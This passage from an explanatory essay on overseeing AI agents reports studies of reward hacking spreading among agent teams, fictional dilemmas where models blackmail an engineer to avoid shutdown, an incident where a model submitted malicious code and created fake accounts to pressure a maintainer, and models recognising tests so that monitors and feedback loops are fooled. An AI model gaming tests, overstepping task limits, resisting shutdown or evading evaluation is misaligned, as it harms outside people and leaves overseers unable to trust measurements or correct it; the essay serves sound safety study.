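A model with more states also needs more recorded runs. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues used 30 runs for each task or driving scenario. To be 95% confident that the car's predicted risk is within ten percentage points of the true one, they would have needed between 185 and 1,016 runs. A stronger guarantee for the household models would take between 530 and about 100,000. Even these guarantees would cover only errors in the estimated probabilities. If the engineer leaves out a fact that matters, such as whether a child is in the kitchen, the forecast can be badly wrong however many runs are recorded.

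### When one agent's cheat reaches the others

All these guardrails monitor a single agent, but developers increasingly use teams of agents that read one another's work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied how cheating spreads in such teams. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with one test that expected a wrong answer. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy a test, so an honest agent could only fail that test or report it. A cheating agent wrote code that returned the wrong answer on that test.

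Most of the experiments used the model GPT-5.6-Luna. The cheating rate was 7% among agents working alone and 94% when a shared record showed a teammate's cheat marked as accepted.

A good check on each submission may not stop agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and accepted only one of 172 cheats, but the rejected cheats stayed in the record, and 34% of the agents that could read them also cheated. It is hard to tell how many of these agents would have cheated anyway. In another experiment with no cheat in the record, 44% of agents cheated when their instructions mentioned that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, and 6% did when that sentence was missing.

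The evidence from larger groups is clearer. Vaid built networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater in each network. Each agent could read the latest code of six neighbours, and nothing in the record marked any code as accepted. In networks where honest agents gave no warnings, the average share of cheating agents rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

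A reviewer that judges each submission correctly can still keep cheats out of the final product, but the more agents cheat, the more often it will miss one. If 30% of 256 agents cheat in every round, that makes about 77 cheats per round, and a reviewer that misses one in 172 will accept one roughly every other round. An accepted cheat is the kind that nearly every agent copied.

A predictive guardrail could catch this only if its world model included the other agents and what they read. Simpler measures helped. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, 12% of agents in the networks were cheating after three rounds, compared with 30% without the warnings. Adding a note to the record that an audit had reversed an acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. The choice of model mattered even more. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases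 where it could see an accepted cheat. An overseer could also delete rejected cheats from the record without forecasting anything, but Vaid has not yet tested whether this would stop the spread.

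## Whether alignment can be maintained by feedback

Guardrails check an agent's actions but don't change the agent. Developers can also retrain the AI model behind the agent when it misbehaves. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), defines a model as aligned if it reliably acts as intended and respects the limits people set for it. If AI systems begin to improve themselves, each version could stray a little further from what people intended. *Maintaining Alignment During RSI As A Feedback Control Problem* argues that developers should measure and correct this deviation after every round of self-improvement.

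### The case for correcting every round

The post describes hypothetical engineers who try to reach Mars by launching a rocket at exactly the right angle. Turbulence and small variations in thrust change the angle slightly, and the rocket misses by millions of kilometres. Real spacecraft arrive because they measure their course and correct it on the way. According to the post, much of the theory of alignment resembles the engineers' plan, because it requires developers to give an AI exactly the right values at the start and then hope to survive.

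Suppose an AI system violates its developers' limits on a fraction $d_n$ of tasks after round $n$, and each round of self-improvement multiplies this rate by 1.2 and adds one percentage point:

$$d_{n+1} = 1.2\,d_n + 0.01.$$

A system that starts with no violations reaches 26% after ten rounds, and one that starts at 1% reaches 32%, so a perfect start gains little. Now suppose the developers test the system after each round, and retraining removes half of the violations:

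$$d_{n+1} = \tfrac12\,\big(1.2\,d_n + 0.01\big).$$

The rate then approaches 1.25% from any starting point. A system that starts at 20% falls to 1.4% after ten rounds. The developers don't need to know why violations increase, but they do need a strong correction. If retraining removed only a fifth of the violations, the rate would settle at 20%.

The post also argues that a rough model of self-improvement would be enough. Most systems respond almost linearly to small deviations, and feedback keeps the deviations small, so a rough model stays accurate. The post suggests that some existing models, such as Claude, may already be close enough to a good state to serve as a starting point.

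Another premise is that a controller can be much simpler than the system it controls, which would let today's AI models help control far more capable ones. Thermostats are one example, and hunger and thirst are simple signals that regulate the behaviour of complex animals. But a clever system can satisfy a simple controller without serving its purpose, as people do when they satisfy a craving for sugar with calorie-free sweeteners. The limits that Xie and Guo and later Liu proved are another reason for caution, since they become much stricter when many quantities affect one another. The premise is therefore most plausible if a few measurements can summarise a model's alignment.

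### Sensors, actuators, a target and a short delay

According to the post, such a feedback loop needs *sensors*, which would be tests that run quickly and cover most of the ways a model can go wrong. Developers can in principle inspect all of a model's weights, activations and code, but the post predicts that making full use of this access will take major advances in interpretability.

The *actuators* are ways to change the model, such as retraining it or editing its activations. Together they must be able to correct every kind of deviation, and the developers must know at least the direction of each actuator's effect, as with the disturbance observer. The developers need a precisely defined *target*, and they must make corrections with a *short delay*.

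Delay is less of a problem for AI than for rockets, because developers can pause an AI system after each round for as long as their tests take, while a rocket keeps moving as engineers think. If each round involves weeks of retraining, people also have time to take part in the checks.

Pausing does not limit what happens within a round. One commenter on the post objects that self-improvement proceeds in finite jumps, and that a small change can have large effects when a system crosses a capability threshold. Developers could take smaller steps, but they may not know which step will cross a threshold.

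A target is harder to supply for alignment than for a rocket. Engineers know where Mars is and how rockets fly, but another commenter points out that nobody knows the equivalent physics of self-improvement. A third says that the target for alignment is vague and that there is no reliable way to measure a model's distance from it. This commenter argues that with such a measure, developers would hardly need control theory, because they could adjust the model's weights directly until the distance was zero.

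This last objection is persuasive. Control theory deals largely with limited actuators, such as a rocket's few thrusters, whereas training can adjust every weight in a model. The theory can still help with delays and instability, but most of the difficulty is in measurement. *Out of Control* (2025) calls for researchers to formalise alignment with control theory. That could show how accurate a sensor has to be, but researchers would still need to develop one.

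A partial reply is that the target need not include everything people value. Developers could aim to keep a model within specific limits, such as never attacking computers outside its task, much as Ammann suggested for specifications. Such a target is clear enough to test, but it omits any harm nobody has listed.

### A broad basin of attraction

The post may also be wrong to describe the danger as small errors that grow. One commenter, who doesn't share this worry, says pessimists expect the first powerful AI to have the wrong goals from the beginning and to accept correction only because it is too weak to gain by resisting. Its measured deviation could then stay small in every round until the AI could resist successfully.

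The post recommends starting with a well-aligned model, whose goals should include staying aligned, so that it accepts pauses and corrections. But this assumes that developers can recognise such a model, which the pessimists doubt.

Christiano (2017), in *Corrigibility*, gives a reason to think the starting point need not be exact. He calls an AI *corrigible* if it helps people find and correct its mistakes, keeps them informed and leaves them in control. An ordinary agent would build successors that share its own preferences, including any errors in them, whereas a corrigible agent would want its successors to share the overseer's preferences. Even if it knows those preferences only roughly, it can predict that the overseer would want its errors to shrink.

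Christiano concludes that corrigible systems form a broad *basin of attraction*, a set of starting points from which a system moves towards the same outcome. Take the rule

$$d_{n+1} = \frac{d_n^2}{0.1}.$$

The basin here includes all deviations below 10%. A deviation of 9% falls to 0.3% in five rounds, while one of 11% rises to 46% in four. Inside the basin, the system corrects small errors by itself, and developers only have to prevent changes large enough to push it out. Christiano compares this to walking along the bottom of a ravine instead of along a balance beam.

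Christiano thinks corrigibility is fairly easy to learn, because an AI doesn't need a detailed model of human values to predict that people want the off switch to work and don't want to be deceived. A more capable AI should predict this better. Eliezer Yudkowsky has objected that an AI might seem corrigible while it is weak, then behave in extreme ways when it becomes more intelligent and reconsiders the principle. Christiano replies that corrigibility would shape how the AI reasons, so the AI would not treat it as a separate principle to reconsider.

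Christiano admits that his argument is informal and that some small changes could still push a system out of the basin. An AI that has learned to be corrigible may also fail in unfamiliar situations. If an AI cooperates only because it shares its overseer's values, a slight difference in values could turn it into an adversary.

*A broad basin of attraction around human values?* (2022) raises the further problem that the overseer's own values may be distorted. For example, people may overvalue a current ideology or prefer advisers who reinforce what they already believe. A corrigible AI would work towards those distorted values, so a good outcome would also require people's values to lie in a basin of attraction around better ones. But if that basin exists, approaches that teach an AI values directly would benefit from it too, and corrigibility would lose some of its advantage.

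The AI can also move the target. People who rely on an AI for advice may come to judge it by standards it helped to form. A commenter on the 2022 post asks whether a series of changes, each of which seemed reasonable at the time, could end in a stable state that we would now reject. A feedback loop would not prevent this, because the measured deviation would be small throughout.

### When training improves only the test

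Anthropic has tried something close to a single round of this feedback. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, measured how often older Claude models misbehaved in fictional dilemmas, for instance by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. They then trained the models in different ways and repeated the test. The results for Claude Sonnet 4 were:

| Training data | Amount | Misbehaviour on the test |
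|---|---|---|
| None added | | 22% |
| Good behaviour in similar dilemmas | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same kind of dilemmas, with better ethical reasoning | about 30 million tokens | 3% |
| More of these reasoned examples | 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to people who face dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

The last two methods worked equally well on this test. In separate automated audits, however, training on dilemmas like those in the test did not reduce misbehaviour, while training on the advice data did, even though the AI in that data only talks to a user and never faces a dilemma itself. Similarly, Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone after training on test-like dilemmas, but it still misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training.

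This is an example of *Goodhart's law*, by which a measure becomes less reliable once people optimise for it. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training directly on test-like cases makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much. For a feedback loop, this is worse than an ineffective correction, because developers also lose the measurement that would show more correction is needed.

The advice result supports the post's argument, though, because it shows that a correction can extend well beyond the cases measured. Reasons seem to matter a lot. When Kutasov and colleagues skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each piece of advice to fit Anthropic's statement of Claude's intended character and values, misbehaviour on the test was 19%. In another experiment, training on documents about that statement and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The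 benefits of such documents also lasted through later reinforcement learning.

Developers need tests that they don't train on to tell a broad correction from a narrow one. These tests become less reliable as developers use them to choose between training methods. Suppose a team tries 20 equally good methods and keeps the one with the best audit score. If random variation in the scores has a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, the winner will look about 3.7 points better than it is. A feedback loop that runs for many rounds therefore needs a supply of new tests.

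### Models that recognise the test

A test can also become unreliable if the model recognises it, even if no one has trained on the test. In July 2026, UK AISI was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's Mythos 5 when the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the limits of the exercise in 9 of 43 runs.

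In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested eight models in 100 simulated hacking exercises. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to outsiders in 60% of runs. Mythos 5.1 did so in 0.3%, and Claude Opus 5.5 never did.

These figures suggest that Anthropic corrected the problem almost completely. However, Järviniemi and colleagues cannot say with confidence how much of the improvement comes from better alignment, because the newer Anthropic models suspected a test far more often than Mythos 5 did. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of runs, though it recognised this in 45% when the researchers asked about the exercise's purpose.

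Earlier experiments suggest the concern is justified. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) describes work in which misbehaviour increased when researchers suppressed models' awareness of being tested. Some of the good behaviour had therefore depended on the models recognising the test. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on one leading model because it so often mentioned being tested.

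Awareness can also make a model look worse than it is, since a model that thinks its surroundings are fake may do things it would not do to real people. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra stated that its tools' results were fabricated, and in 32% it tried to deliver malicious code. It might try to deliver such code more or less often in real use. Järviniemi and colleagues still advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence. In the real incident, Mythos 5 had also wrongly described its target as simulated.

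A low rate may reflect a lack of skill. GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code, but it mostly cited practical obstacles rather than harm as its reasons. The more capable GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 7% of runs, and GPT-6 Astra in 32%. This resembles the pessimists' scenario in one respect, because a problem stayed invisible until the models became more capable. It is not evidence that the models were hiding goals of their own. Järviniemi and colleagues think Mythos 5 was most likely trying too hard to complete its task.

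Asking a model about its intentions is not a reliable substitute. In replays of the incident, the researchers edited Mythos 5's summary of its earlier work to include up to 16 notes indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. The more notes they added, the more often the model said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person, but even with all 16 it attacked in every run. When they also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in situations where they would have said, if asked, that attacking caused harm.

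The models' written reasoning has similar weaknesses. Mythos 5 sometimes concluded that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained instructions for AI coding assistants, though human programmers use such assistants too. A monitor that reads this reasoning may accept the excuse. Depending on the model, 43% to 89% of attacks involved no explicit reasoning about harm to real people.

Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, expects written reasoning to become less informative as models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Mythos 5.2 is already much better at unwritten reasoning than earlier Claude models, so Lindsey's team at Anthropic is working on monitors that read activations. Activations may also help address the problem of models recognising when they are being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* cites an experiment in which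 changing a model's activations made its behaviour in tests more like its behaviour in ordinary use.

### When the system can model its overseer

A model that recognises tests can change what the overseer measures, whether or not it is trying to deceive anyone. A tank's temperature, by contrast, doesn't depend on whether anyone is reading the thermometer. Even the opponent in Xie and Guo's proof, who picks the worst response to every correction, cannot falsify the overseer's measurements.

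Suppose the self-improving AI from the first example has settled at 1.25%, and developers still correct it after every round. It now gets better at recognising tests, so the tests reveal 95% of its violations in the first round, 90% in the second and none in the twentieth. Retraining removes half of the violations the tests reveal.

| Round | Share of violations revealed | Measured rate | True rate before retraining |
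|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 2.4% | 2.5% |
| 5 | 75% | 2.3% | 3.1% |
| 10 | 50% | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| 15 | 25% | 2.2% | 8.7% |
| 20 | 0% | 0% | 21.2% |

The measured rate hardly changes for 15 rounds and then falls to zero, while the true rate rises more than eightfold. If the tests reveal a share $q$ of the violations, feedback can contain the growth only as long as

$$1.2\left(1 - \frac q2\right) < 1,$$

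which means $q$ must stay above one third. The measurements do not show when $q$ passes this limit.

Realistic tests can limit the damage. Let $\delta$ be the total variation distance between the situations a model meets in tests and those it meets in use, including every clue it could notice. The model's behaviour can depend only on what it perceives, so

$$\big|P(\text{violation in tests}) - P(\text{violation in use})\big| \le \delta.$$

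If the best possible guesser could tell tests from real use 60% of the time, when both are equally common, $\delta$ is 0.2. A model with no violations in tests could then still have a violation rate of 20% in use. To limit that rate to 1%, the guesser would have to be right no more than 50.5% of the time. And if one real situation in a thousand never appears in the tests, a model could misbehave in all of them without any violations in testing. This is a serious gap if one violation can do irreversible harm.

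Developers can avoid differences between tests and real use by checking a random sample of real tasks, provided the model cannot predict which ones they will check. But a violation may already have caused harm by the time they find it.

A system that responds to measurement weakens both bases for oversight. A local monitor fails if the system can keep the reading normal while doing harm, as the heating program could by warming only the top of the tank. An overseer's world model also learns from readings, and if these come from tests that the system recognises, the model learns how the system behaves in tests and may mispredict how it behaves in use. The system can also exploit the world model's errors, as any planner may.

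An overseer can make a world model less vulnerable by not relying on predictions of what the AI will choose to do. The model would allow for every later action open to the AI, and the overseer would block any step that would leave the AI able to cause harm that nobody could prevent. This doesn't require the AI to be honest or well-intentioned. However, the overseer has to block more harmless actions, as with the vague models of the city's electricity demand. It still needs some measurements of the outside world that the AI cannot influence.
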